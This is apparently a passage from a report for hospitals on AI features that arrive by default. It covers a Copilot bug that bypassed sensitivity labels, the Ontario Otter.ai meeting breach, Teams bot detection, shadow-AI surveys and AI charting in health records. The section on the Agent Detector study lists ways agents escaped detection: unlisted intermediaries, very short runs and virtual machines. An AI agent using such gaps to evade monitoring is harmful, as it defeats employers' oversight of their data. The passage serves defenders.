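Others regard the dependence as part of buying cloud software. Banerjee (2026) asked in *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, how vulnerable customers' protections were. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that nothing can protect data from a change in the provider's code, whether intentional or not, and suggested that worried customers look into holding their own encryption keys. That would probably not have stopped this fault, because Outlook has to decrypt a message before its author can read it, and Copilot was working on the author's behalf.

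Michev is right about the dependence, but that is no reason to abandon the rule. Tony Redmond of Office 365 IT Pros told The Stack that the labels and the policy were sound and that a bug had stopped them from working. Without the rule, Copilot could use confidential mail from every folder all the time. Customers can still reduce the time it takes to notice a failure.

### A test that would have caught it

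Office 365 IT Pros questioned how Microsoft tests its software, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items and checking that folder is easy. Customers could have checked it too. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, recommends that they confirm Copilot really enforces their labels and rules. A hospital could adapt the Project Bunny test with two test accounts and some invented patients:

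1. Send a labelled email about one invented patient from the first account to the second.
2. Leave a labelled draft about another invented patient in the first account.
3. Send an unlabelled email about a third, to confirm that Copilot can find mail at all.
4. Ask Copilot about all three names from the first account, and about the two sent emails from the second.
5. Read the answers. Copilot may list a labelled email as a source, but any detail from inside it means that the rule has failed.

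Testing from the sender's account matters most because the fault did not affect inboxes. A tester who asked Copilot only from the recipient's account would have seen the rule working the whole time. Testers should also wait at least four hours after changing a rule, because Microsoft says an update can take that long to reach Copilot.

If the fault was present by 21 January, a weekly test would have found it by 28 January, six days before Microsoft's first alert. A monthly test on the first would have found it two days before the alert, but one on the fifteenth might have missed it because the fix had already reached some tenants. A single test before launch is even less reliable, because if an update caused the fault, a hospital that tested the rule only in the autumn would have recorded a pass.

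The test still runs on Microsoft's software, but the tester judges the result from the answer on the screen, not from Microsoft's logs or alerts. The test has become slightly easier since July 2026, when Microsoft announced a standard message for users whose content a rule has blocked. Researchers have found other security flaws in Copilot products, which is a reason to keep testing after this fault. The tester should report any failure to the hospital's privacy officer the same day, because the 60 days for notifying patients may already have started.

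## The note-taking agent in an Ontario hospital meeting

On 23 September 2024, a note-taking agent called Otter.ai joined an online meeting of physicians at an Ontario hospital. It recorded them discussing seven patients with liver disease, then emailed a summary to people on the invitation list. A physician who had left the hospital the year before had installed Otter on a personal device. No vendor had added it to the hospital's software, and it had not arrived through an update. Defaults still mattered, because Otter could join every meeting in a user's calendar without asking about each one.

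The details come from *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, dated 27 October 2025. An analyst in the commissioner's office wrote it, relying on what the hospital had reported. The letter identifies neither the hospital nor the meeting platform.

### How Otter got into the meeting

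The physician left the hospital in June 2023. He had used a personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy. The law professor Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the hospital deactivated his work email account, but this did not remove his personal address from the invitation. The meeting organiser didn't remove it either, so he kept receiving invitations to the liver rounds for 15 months.

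According to Deeth Williams Wall's *An Otter disaster*, he opened an Otter account with the same personal address in September 2024 and gave Otter access to his calendar. Otter found the link to the rounds, joined the meeting and transcribed it. The hospital found out when Otter emailed participants a summary and gave them access to the transcript. These covered the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients, all of whom had been inpatients.

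The Canadian HR Reporter headline *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients* is misleading, because Otter sent the email to people on the meeting's list, not to patients.

The physician could have opened the meeting link himself at any time in those 15 months. Otter used access he may have forgotten he had. Similarly, an agent searching a hospital's files can open old folders that nobody reads.

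### Automatic joining and sharing

Otter can connect to a user's Google or Outlook calendar at sign-up. It then scans upcoming events for links and joins the meetings on Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams, according to Carleton College's *An uninvited guest*. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville tells users how to turn off the "Auto-join all meetings" setting. Both schools' instructions suggest that automatic joining is on by default once a user connects a calendar. The commissioner's letter doesn't record whether the physician had chosen automatic joining or knew about it.

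A separate setting controls who receives the notes. The University of Waterloo's *Stop Otter.ai from joining meetings and sharing transcripts* warns that Otter shares transcripts by default.

Automatic joining is useful to someone who has six meetings a day and wants notes from all of them, but that person may be the only one in any given meeting who agreed to it.

Sharing a transcript can also bring in new users. UIC's *How do I protect my Zoom sessions from AI Bots?* explains that people may have to sign up with the note-taking service to read a transcript, and that the bot may then start joining their meetings too. Anyone on the Ontario list who signed up could have brought Otter into other hospital meetings.

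Otter can keep joining meetings after a user has cancelled the subscription or stopped opening the app, according to Bitdefender's *Otter AI Keeps Joining Your Meetings Uninvited?*. To stop this, the user has to turn off automatic joining or disconnect the calendar. By October 2025 the automatic joining setting had an option called "Meetings I manually select", but SCRMC's *Turning Off Otter AI notetaker* (2025) notes that choosing it doesn't affect meetings for which the user had already switched Otter on individually.

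After the breach, the hospital told staff to remove Otter and similar tools from their devices. That may not have been enough, since deleting an app from a phone can leave the account connected to the calendar until the user disconnects it.

### Which control would have stopped it

Several controls could have prevented the recording or limited what happened afterwards.

| What happened | Control that would have broken the chain | Who could have applied it |
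|---|---|---|
| The physician used a personal address for hospital meetings | Allow only hospital addresses on invitations to clinical meetings | Hospital |
| The address stayed on the invitation after he left | Remove all of a leaver's addresses from recurring meetings | Hospital |
| Otter joined from his calendar | Turn off automatic joining | Physician, or Otter through its default |
| Otter entered the meeting | Make the host admit each participant | Hospital |
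| Physicians discussed patients while Otter recorded | Check the participant list first and remove unknown tools | Host and participants |
| Otter emailed the summary | Turn off automatic sharing | Physician, or Otter through its default |

The best single control would have been to remove the physician from the invitation when he left. This would have worked even if nobody at the hospital had heard of Otter, and would also have kept out the physician himself and anyone else using his calendar. Closing his work account was not enough, so the hospital also needed to search its recurring meetings for outside addresses.

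Requiring the host to admit each participant could also have kept Otter out, but only if the host had noticed it that morning. Checking the participant list would also have relied on someone noticing Otter, and on Otter being visible there.

Turning off sharing would have kept the summary out of other people's inboxes, but Otter would still have recorded the meeting. The hospital might then never have learned that a former physician's account held a transcript about its patients.

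### Recovering the information and telling patients

The hospital cancelled Otter's invitation and told people to delete the emailed summary. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had either deleted it or never received it. Because the hospital combined those two answers, the number who received the summary is unknown.

The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. If any of them left before the meeting, the physician was not the only former colleague still on the list. The commissioner's office recommended that the hospital itself delete the email from their hospital accounts and contact any of them who had received it at an outside address.

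The physician confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his accounts and devices, but he did not respond when the hospital told him to ask Otter to delete its copy of the recording. The commissioner's office concluded that the hospital should have asked Otter directly, because the hospital was the custodian of the information under Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA). Thirteen months after the meeting, it recommended that the hospital do so, and that the hospital's privacy office contact the vendor immediately in any similar case.

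The hospital presumably went through the physician because he held the account. Otter could refuse a direct request from a hospital that wasn't its customer, but making the request takes one email and gives the hospital a dated record that it tried.

On 17 December 2024 the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and wrote to the five patients who were still alive. For the two who had died, it sent a copy of the letter to one patient's estate trustee and added a copy to the other's electronic record, because that patient had no known trustee.

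These letters went out 85 days after the meeting. HIPAA doesn't apply in Ontario, but an American hospital that discovered such a breach on the day of the meeting would have had to notify patients by 22 November. The commissioner's office did not criticise the timing.

### What the hospital changed, and what the regulator added

The hospital set its firewall to block people on site from using Otter and similar tools. This may deter current staff, but a physician who had left 15 months earlier could still have connected Otter to a personal calendar.

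The physician's privacy training in 2021 and 2022 had not covered AI. Medical learners received new training in late June 2025, and other staff were due to receive it that autumn. The training includes a warning about fines of up to C$200,000 for individuals and C$1 million for organisations. The hospital also revised its technology policy in June 2025. Staff must use only approved AI tools when handling patients' information, and should check meetings for unapproved tools and remove them before discussing patients. Neither change would have reached the former physician, but the meeting check could have led a colleague to notice Otter.

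The commissioner's office made eight recommendations. Three dealt with recovering the information: the direct request to Otter, the 12 unconfirmed emails and the change to the breach protocol. Any hospital might need to take these steps after an outside company received patients' data, whether or not AI was involved.

The recommendation most likely to prevent a repeat is an audit of how the hospital removes departing staff's access, including calendar invitations. This is ordinary access management, as is a clearer rule against using personal devices for hospital work, though that rule would not have applied to someone who no longer worked there.

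Another recommendation was to mention administrative monetary penalties in policies and training. Ontario introduced these penalties for privacy breaches in January 2024. Mondaq's *PHIPA Decision 298* describes their first use, in the case of a physician who searched a shared record system 146 times for newborn boys so he could offer their parents circumcisions at his private clinic. A penalty is better suited to deliberate misuse like this than to a recording that the physician in the Otter case may not have known the software was making.

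Only two recommendations dealt specifically with AI tools. One asked the hospital to ensure that its AI governance, including its committee, testing and vendor contracts, met the commissioner's guidance. This is sensible when a hospital buys AI scribes, which write up clinical conversations, but it would have done little here because nobody had asked the hospital to approve Otter.

The other was to enforce a lobby, an online waiting room, for every virtual meeting where people discuss patients' information. The host would have to admit each participant manually. A lobby keeps out agents and also uninvited people, such as a former employee who still has an old link.

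The hospital had until 27 January 2026 to report its progress. The next day, the privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia each published non-binding guidance on AI scribes, according to Aird & Berlis' *The rise of AI scribes*. McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks* cites the Otter breach to show why provincial guidance matters.

Ontario's guidance calls for a privacy impact assessment before a hospital introduces any AI system that handles personal information, as Baker McKenzie's *Canada Ontario AI scribe guidance signals emerging regulatory baseline* (2026) explains. The hospital in this case never introduced Otter, so nothing prompted it to carry out an assessment. The guidance also calls for a written record of the AI systems a hospital has authorised. That record would be more useful here, because a meeting host could remove any note-taker not listed in it without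 judging whether the tool was safe.

### Detecting outside bots in Teams

Since the breach, Microsoft has added bot detection to Teams meetings. This could have helped the Ontario hospital only if the physicians were using Teams.

Microsoft's *Identify external bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026) announced the feature in March 2026 as notice MC1251206. The feature is on by default for all tenants. Topedia's *Meeting Bot Detection in Microsoft Teams* (2026) records that Microsoft first expected to finish the rollout in June, then in July. The final version of the notice gave the end of October as the completion date.

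When a participant joins, Teams checks technical and behavioural signals for signs of an outside bot. It labels a suspected bot and holds it in the lobby until someone admits it, even if the organiser has set the meeting to let everyone in directly, according to Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization*. Microsoft has removed the one-click option for admitting identified bots, and Teams warns organisers if choosing "Admit all" would let one in. That warning matters in large clinical meetings, where a busy host is unlikely to check dozens of names.

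Redmond (2026) checked the Teams setting for notetaking bots and found, in *Notetaking Bots Controlled by New Teams Meeting Policy*, that it requires approval by default, which helps a hospital whose administrator does nothing.

Microsoft warns that Teams' bot detection will miss some bots and may mistake some people for bots. It doesn't cover webinars, town halls (Teams' format for large events) or bots that the organisation manages itself. Some meeting settings also let presenters admit bots, so Microsoft advises customers to limit this power to organisers and co-organisers. The policy applies to meetings that the organisation hosts, so it doesn't protect a hospital's doctors when they join another hospital's rounds.

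A stricter option blocks detected bots without asking the organiser. It is off by default, and administrators can apply it to particular users or groups, according to itelio's *Admin policy to automatically block identified external meeting bots from joining meetings* (2026). A hospital could block bots from its clinicians' meetings while letting its communications team approve them individually. In November, Microsoft's document of the same title (2026) gave that month as the end of the rollout, later than first planned.

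Blocking could also shut out a person whom Teams has mistaken for a bot. Under the default setting, an organiser can admit that person from the lobby and mark them as human. A hospital should test whether organisers can still do this with blocking on before it relies on blocking for urgent case discussions.

Microsoft plans to let administrators create a list of permitted outside bots from January 2027, according to ChangePilot. It also plans to release reports on detected bots, in preview that month and in full in February. The list should let a hospital admit a note-taker it has assessed and block other outside bots. The reports could show a hospital how often outside bots join its meetings, and so whether cases like the Ontario one are rare there.

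Some customers suspect that Microsoft is restricting rival note-takers to sell more Copilot licences. Microsoft replies that these tools take confidential meeting content outside the customer's tenant. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Meetings to Block Third-Party Recording Bots* (2026) sides with Microsoft on balance, partly because bot detection comes with the basic Teams software and customers can turn it off. Microsoft may have a commercial motive, but the Ontario breach is strong evidence that the privacy risk is real.

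Even perfect detection would catch only bots that join the meeting. Otter also has a mobile app, and a phone running it beside a loudspeaker could record the same discussion without entering the online meeting's lobby.

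## How common unapproved AI is, and whether it can be detected

The Ontario hospital found out about Otter only because Otter emailed its notes to people on the invitation list. Most unapproved AI leaves no such obvious sign, so researchers estimate how common it is by questioning workers, interviewing managers and studying data breaches. A newer method scans work computers for agents, and an experiment from November 2026 tested how well this works.

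### What the surveys measured

Academics at the University of Melbourne led the largest survey, working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. More than 48,000 people in 47 countries took part, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The part about work covered more than 32,000 of them, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

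In KPMG (2025), 44% of people who use AI at work said they had used it at least once in ways that broke policies or guidelines, including 13% who had done so only rarely. Since 27% of employees never use AI at work, this is roughly a third of all employees. Only 40% said their employer had a policy on generative AI, so some were probably thinking of other rules, such as those on confidential data.

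More worrying for a hospital, 48% of the same AI users had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public AI tool, and 56% had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to. The survey was anonymous, but KPMG warns that people may still have understated their use.

In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, one in five organisations reported a breach involving unapproved AI, and another 11% didn't know whether they had had one. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so a hospital can't use the figure to estimate how likely it is to have one involving unapproved AI. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study for IBM, which sells security software.

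Cybersecurity Dive reports that in IBM's 2026 edition, unapproved AI featured in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share. The new sample was 602 organisations (IBM, 2026). Use of unapproved AI probably did rise, but IBM studies different organisations each year, and investigators may now be more likely to look for it.

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Managers at all but one organisation reported unapproved AI use, and one manager estimated that 80 or 90% of staff used it. The one organisation without reported use had blocked unapproved tools early.

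| Source | Sample and period | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Employees in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | AI users who had broken workplace rules on AI | 44% |
| IBM, 2025 report | 600 organisations with breaches from March 2024 to February 2025 | Organisations with a breach involving unapproved AI | 20% |
| IBM, 2026 report | 602 organisations with breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | Security incidents involving unapproved AI | 43% |
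| Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues | 27 Australian organisations, December 2025 to April 2026 | Organisations whose managers reported unapproved AI | 26 |

The results differ mainly because they measure different things. If only one worker in twenty used unapproved AI, almost every organisation with 100 staff would have at least one such worker. The Australian figure could therefore be close to 100% even if most staff followed the rules. IBM's figures are lower because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

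A 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn found a still higher figure, with 78% of AI users bringing their own AI tools to work. But some of their employers may have allowed it, and Microsoft sells an approved alternative, so it may benefit from a high figure.

None of these figures is specific to hospitals, law firms or banks, so a hospital that wants to know its own rate will have to measure it. Healthcare made up 2% of IBM's 2025 sample, or about 12 organisations, so each accounts for about eight percentage points of any healthcare figure. Finance made up 14%, and IBM groups law firms with accountants and consultants. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues caution that healthcare and finance may differ from the industries they studied.

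### Why the breach costs don't show cause

IBM's 2025 report also found that breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a lot of unapproved AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none, a difference of $670,000. This comparison doesn't show that a hospital would save that much by getting rid of unapproved AI.

IBM examined 30 factors one at a time, without holding the others constant. Organisations with a severe shortage of security staff paid $1.57 million more than those with little or no shortage. An understaffed security team is also less likely to notice unapproved AI, so many of these organisations may also be the ones with unapproved AI. The average American breach cost $10.22 million, against $4.44 million worldwide, so if American organisations in the sample used more unapproved AI, part of the $670,000 would reflect higher American costs.

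A breach's high cost could also be the reason unapproved AI is found, because expensive breaches get longer investigations, which are more likely to turn up a forgotten chatbot account.

IBM's other comparison is more relevant to hospitals. Breaches that involved unapproved AI cost about $200,000 more than the average breach and took six days longer to find and contain. Unapproved AI could plausibly cause such a delay, since security staff don't know where to look. But this is also a difference between averages, which doesn't show cause. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar organisations or follow the same ones as their use of unapproved AI changed.

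### How a detector looks for agents

None of the Australian managers had found unapproved agents, but they may have had no way to detect any. An employer can log visits to a chatbot's website, but an agent can be a short script on one laptop. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that fewer than half of organisations actively secure the accounts that software, including agents, uses to reach their systems.

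Canale and Soulis built and tested Agent Detector, a free program that looks for agents on Windows computers (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). They sort agents into nine classes. Six consist mostly of named products: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, AI add-ons for other editors, programs that run AI models on the computer itself, and browsers with agents. The other three are toolkits for building agents, home-made agents, and supporting software such as MCP servers.

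Agents can leave six kinds of evidence on a computer. Canale and Soulis compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a short home-made script.

| Evidence | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|
| Program's identity | Recognisable from where it was installed | Only Python, a common programming language |
| Current activity | Running commands | Running commands |
| Network connections | Connected to Anthropic | Connected to Anthropic |
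| Installation records | An editor add-on and other installed files | None |
| Settings | Its own settings and data folders | None |
| Past use | Recent activity in its history folder | None |

A list of installed software would include Claude Code but not the script. The script's behaviour isn't enough to identify it either, because many ordinary programs connect to the internet and run commands.

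Canale and Soulis argue formally that a detector that looks only at behaviour cannot distinguish an agent from a harmless program that behaves the same way, even when their identities, or those of the services they contact, differ. The detector will either miss the agent or flag the harmless program.

Agent Detector therefore combines the two. Its main rule looks for a program that is connected to a known AI service and has also started another program to run commands. Its catalogue lists 39 tools and has 184 entries for AI services. It also checks settings, installed software and past use, but it doesn't read prompts or document contents.

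### The test and its results

Canale and Soulis ran 12 imitation agents on one laptop, along with three pieces of AI software that weren't agents and nine harmless programs. Most of the imitation agents contacted real AI services with invalid passwords, so they sent no real data and cost nothing. Three of the harmless programs were identical to agents except that they contacted an ordinary service instead of an AI service. In each test, Agent Detector scanned the computer three times within about half a minute of the program starting.

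For comparison, Canale and Soulis tried two simple rules based on behaviour and a detector that only recognised program names. They ran every test five times with an ordinary user's rights and counted an agent as found if a detector caught it in most runs.

| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | False alarms, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |
| Behaviour rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
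| Behaviour rule for scripting programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Program names only | 0 | 0 |

When they repeated the five runs with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents, again with no false alarms.

These results support the argument about behaviour, since both behaviour rules raised alarms on all three copies. They are much weaker evidence of how Agent Detector would perform across a hospital. It raised no alarms on the nine harmless programs, but with so few programs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about a third. It caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis also acknowledge that they corrected earlier versions that had failed some of these same tests.

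Timing is a bigger problem, because in normal use Agent Detector scans once an hour, not seconds after an agent starts. Many AI companies share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the program identifies them from a temporary record of sites the computer has looked up. Each entry lasts between one and five minutes, so the hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps the same connection open for an hour.

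Anthropic has its own addresses, which avoids that problem, but an agent that connects now and then is still hard to detect. Canale and Soulis scanned for one such agent 40 times at random moments and found it 15 times. At that rate, eight hourly scans would almost certainly detect an agent that worked all day, but they could easily miss one that ran for ten minutes.

Agent Detector missed three other agents. One reached its AI model through an intermediary that wasn't in the catalogue, one ran for only five seconds, and one ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one.

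Finding agents matters more if agents can create other agents. In a simple model by Canale and Soulis, an organisation removes a share δ of its unapproved tools each month. A share φ of the tools are agents, and each agent creates σ new tools a month. The total grows exponentially if σφ is greater than δ. In their example, agents add 10% a month. The total keeps growing if the organisation removes 5% a month, but settles at ten tools per employee if it removes 15%. They know of no measurement of σ, so the model is not a forecast.

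### Agents inside approved products

Agent Detector would probably miss the agent that arrived in Word through an update. Canale and Soulis note that their main rule misses agents that edit files without starting another program. Agent Detector also reports whether each tool is approved, but not what the tool can do. If a hospital had approved Copilot when it only answered questions, Agent Detector would still report Copilot as approved after it began editing files.

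Agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud leave nothing on the computer to find. Agent Detector also ignores browser traffic, which it leaves to the employer's web filters. It would almost certainly have missed Otter, which joined the Ontario meeting through a former physician's calendar.

An update can cause a false detection. One folder used to be a sign of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, until the Copilot software built into a code editor began using it too. An earlier version of the catalogue then reported traces of the command-line agent on a computer that didn't have it. Canale and Soulis fixed the entry, but someone has to keep checking such details as products change.

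Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint security software can also find agents on computers. It looks for particular products, so it misses home-made agents, and it doesn't tell the user. Agent Detector makes users acknowledge a notice about their employer's policy but doesn't block anything. This seems a sensible way to treat a doctor who didn't know the rules. But hourly records could show when each person works with an agent, so Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume they need a data protection assessment under the GDPR.

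### Whether approved tools replace unapproved ones

A practical argument for turning AI assistants on by default is that staff then have less reason to use unapproved ones. A doctor who already has Copilot in Word may not bother to paste a referral letter into a free chatbot. If the hospital leaves Copilot off until each department asks for it, many doctors will keep using the chatbot.

The Australian interviews offer some support. Many organisations had introduced approved tools, most often Copilot, to reduce unapproved use, and managers thought this had lowered the risk. One manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that staff who get no AI tools from their employer will find their own.

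But unapproved use continued alongside the approved tools. Some staff had formed habits before the employer offered anything, and others found that the approved tool couldn't do what they needed. In the global survey, 70% of those who use AI at work use free public tools and 42% use tools from their employer, so at least 12% use both.

Neither study measured unapproved use before and after an employer introduced an assistant. A hospital could estimate the effect by giving Copilot to some departments first and comparing their visits to public AI sites with those of departments still waiting. This comparison would miss use on personal phones but would be better evidence than managers' impressions.

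Even if approved tools do replace unapproved ones, the hospital can review an assistant first and then turn it on for everyone itself. The argument supports a vendor's default mainly where the hospital would otherwise take months to decide or never decide.

### What the evidence on bans can support

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) concludes that a ban barely changes risk. Canale and Soulis cite this as a finding, but it comes from a model whose assumptions guarantee it.

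The model has five levels of control, with a ban at the bottom. It measures the gap between the protection that AI risk frameworks promise and what an employer can enforce when staff use personal accounts:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of technical controls in use)

Bello and Hastings assume that an employer with a ban uses none of the seven types of technical control, which include web filters and data loss prevention. Their model therefore describes an unenforced ban, and the gap stays at 0.77. Adding one control, such as a web filter, would reduce the gap to 0.67, and using all seven would reduce it to 0.08. Bello and Hastings say the model shows the direction of effects but doesn't measure them.

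The global survey seems to offer stronger evidence. Among AI users whose employers had banned generative AI, 67% reported behaviour such as uploading sensitive information, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. KPMG reads this as a sign that bans may not work.

However, these percentages leave out anyone who doesn't use AI at work. Suppose a ban persuades 90 of 100 employees to stop using AI, and seven of the other ten upload sensitive information. The survey would record a rate of 70%, even though most of the staff had stopped using AI. Some employers may also have introduced bans because their staff were already misusing AI.

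The Australian evidence on blocking is mixed. The only organisation that reported no unapproved AI had blocked it early, but managers at other organisations pointed out that staff can photograph a screen or use their own phones, which the employer can't monitor. In 2026, an employee of an American community bank used a personal device to upload customers' details to an unapproved AI tool. Blocking probably reduces use on work computers, but nobody has shown how much of that use moves to phones.

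### Approved products with unreviewed functions

A new button in Outlook is harder to label unapproved than a free chatbot on a doctor's phone. The hospital has approved Outlook and may have approved Copilot, but nobody there has reviewed what the button does.

Several of the Australian managers had this problem. One said vendors "were effectively turning [features] on" in approved products. Another said the mention of AI could be buried in small print, and a third said vendors changed the underlying model whenever they wanted. Staff then tried the new features to see what they did. One manager gave the example of an AI analysis that reveals a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule.

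Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues count unreviewed functions as a form of shadow AI, alongside public tools and software that technical staff set up themselves. The term makes sense for a hospital, since patients' data may reach a function that nobody has assessed, but it describes the staff less well, because they have used an approved product as its maker intended.

Most of the usual measurements would miss the use of AI functions that arrive through default updates. A nurse who searches an inbox with a new Copilot function could truthfully say in a survey that they had broken no rules. A log of visits to public AI sites wouldn't show the search either. A hospital that replaced ChatGPT with Copilot could therefore record a fall in unapproved AI use while its staff used more and more functions that nobody had reviewed.

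That hospital might still be safer than before. Its contract with Microsoft covers most of Copilot, whereas a doctor's personal chatbot account usually comes with no business associate agreement. But the hospital would need to approve functions as well as products. Its records could list "drafts replies to the open message" and "searches the whole inbox" as separate entries for Copilot in Outlook, each with the date of its review. A function added by an update would have no date, so staff could see that it still needed review.

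A small clinic couldn't keep such a list for every change, but it could limit the list to functions that access new data or act on a user's behalf. These made up 11 of the 23 changes in the five weeks of Microsoft release notes.

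## AI features delivered through hospital record systems

An electronic health record is the software a hospital uses to keep patients' notes, test results, orders and bills. Hospitals rarely change record vendors, so they get many new functions from their existing vendor. In 2026 these included agents that listen to a consultation and write it up. Record vendors appear to give hospitals more choice than Microsoft does over when a feature starts. But mistakes can do more harm, because the text goes into the patient's record, where the next doctor will rely on it.

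### Epic's AI Charting

Epic, the largest American health record vendor, released AI Charting in the first week of February 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. The tool listens during a visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues orders based on the conversation. If a doctor tells a patient they need a blood test, the order should be queued by the end of the visit. The doctor can also change the note's layout by voice, for example by asking for the history as a bulleted list.

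AI Charting appears to be opt-in for hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems navigate Epic's growing AI portfolio* describes health system leaders evaluating which of Epic's new AI tools to add to their record systems. Customers can also keep using other companies' note-taking AI, according to Digital Health's *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool*. But Epic did not say in its launch announcement who switches AI Charting on, whether any of it is on by default, or what a hospital can test before its doctors use it. Hospitals should get those answers in writing and ask separately about functions added later.

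Epic plans to take AI Charting beyond documentation. An Epic vice president told Healthcare Dive that it would become "an active assistant in the room". Epic's other plans for 2026 included agents for discharge planning and patient flow, and a presurgical risk calculator. As with Copilot, a hospital's approval of the original function, in this case to save typing, is a poor guide to the later ones.

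Epic also reported that clinicians were using Insights, which summarises a patient's chart before a visit, more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. Usage may have grown because doctors find the summaries useful or because more hospitals turned them on, but these figures, like Copilot's, do not show whether the output was right.

At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, Epic's AI drafts messages that explain test results to patients in plain language. Clinicians can review and edit each draft, which makes them the main check on the software, as users are when Copilot proposes edits in Word.

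Oracle Health, a rival vendor, has sold its Clinical AI Agent for longer. In August 2026 Oracle said that the agent's note-writing had saved American physicians more than 400,000 hours in nearly two years. Oracle is also adding AI to medical coding, which turns treatment into billing codes. Epic already has an AI coding tool, Penny, which more than 200 organisations use for professional bills. Epic says that coding-related refusals by insurers have fallen by more than 20% at many of them. These are the vendors' own figures, and they do not measure whether the records are accurate; an insurer can, for example, pay a bill that describes the wrong treatment.

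Oracle's customers should ask the same questions about defaults and testing as Epic's.

### How many hospitals check their vendor's AI

The best national figures cover predictive AI, which gives patients a score or category, such as their risk of returning to hospital within a month. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a federally funded survey of American hospitals. In 2024, 71% of the 2,080 hospitals that answered the question used predictive AI within their record system. Of those, 80% used models from their record vendor, which is about 57% of all hospitals.

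Among hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Among customers of the market-leading record vendor, almost certainly Epic, 90% used it, compared with 50% of other vendors' customers.

Most hospitals that used predictive AI reported checking at least some of their models.

| Check | Any models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
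|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The last column is the most worrying because nearly all the hospitals that didn't report checking their models said they didn't know whether they had. Very few said they did no checks. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's software, usually the chief information officer. If that person can't say whether anyone has tested a model, the hospital would struggle to notice that an update had made the model worse.

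A study in *Health Affairs* found lower rates. Among hospitals using AI or predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The study probably drew on the 2023 round of the same federal survey, because its figures for the most common uses are almost identical. Its lower rates are also close to the 63% and 44% of hospitals that reported in that round that they checked all or most of their models. The gap between the two sources may therefore come mainly from how much checking each required before counting a hospital.

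MedTech Dive reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally, possibly because hospitals able to build a model also employ people able to test one. Whatever the reason, models that arrive with the record system are more likely to go to hospitals that don't test them. A vendor's testing can't fully make up for this, since a model that works well on the patients whose data it was trained on may work badly on a hospital's own patients.

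Hospitals were also less likely to report checking models locally when they used them for billing than when they used them to predict inpatients' risks. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly see administrative AI as less risky. Billing was the fastest-growing use in the federal survey. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year.

Both sets of figures predate AI Charting, and Chang and colleagues did not count software that writes text. A hospital may test its sepsis alert every year without ever having tested the software that drafts its notes.

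### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, have used general AI chat tools to write clinical notes. The department's inspector general examined VA GPT, which the department made itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, both of which staff could use with patients' information.

The VA inspector general first warned of a risk to patients in January 2026, in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It published its full findings on 11 June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), reporting that the department had given clinical staff the tools without oversight or safeguards.

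VA has no way to measure how much clinical work staff do with the tools, so the inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising care. The sample shows that staff were using general-purpose tools for much the same work as AI Charting, but it can't show how often they used the prompts, because people share the ones they find useful.

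VA was also piloting a product made for that work, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to visits and drafts notes. Federal agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's health. VA classified the scribe as high-impact, but not the chat tools.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
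| Made for | Clinical notes | General office work |
| Status during the review | Pilot | Available to VA staff |
| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Testing before deployment | Required | Not required |
| Assessment of possible effects | Required | Not required |
| Ongoing monitoring | Required | Not required |

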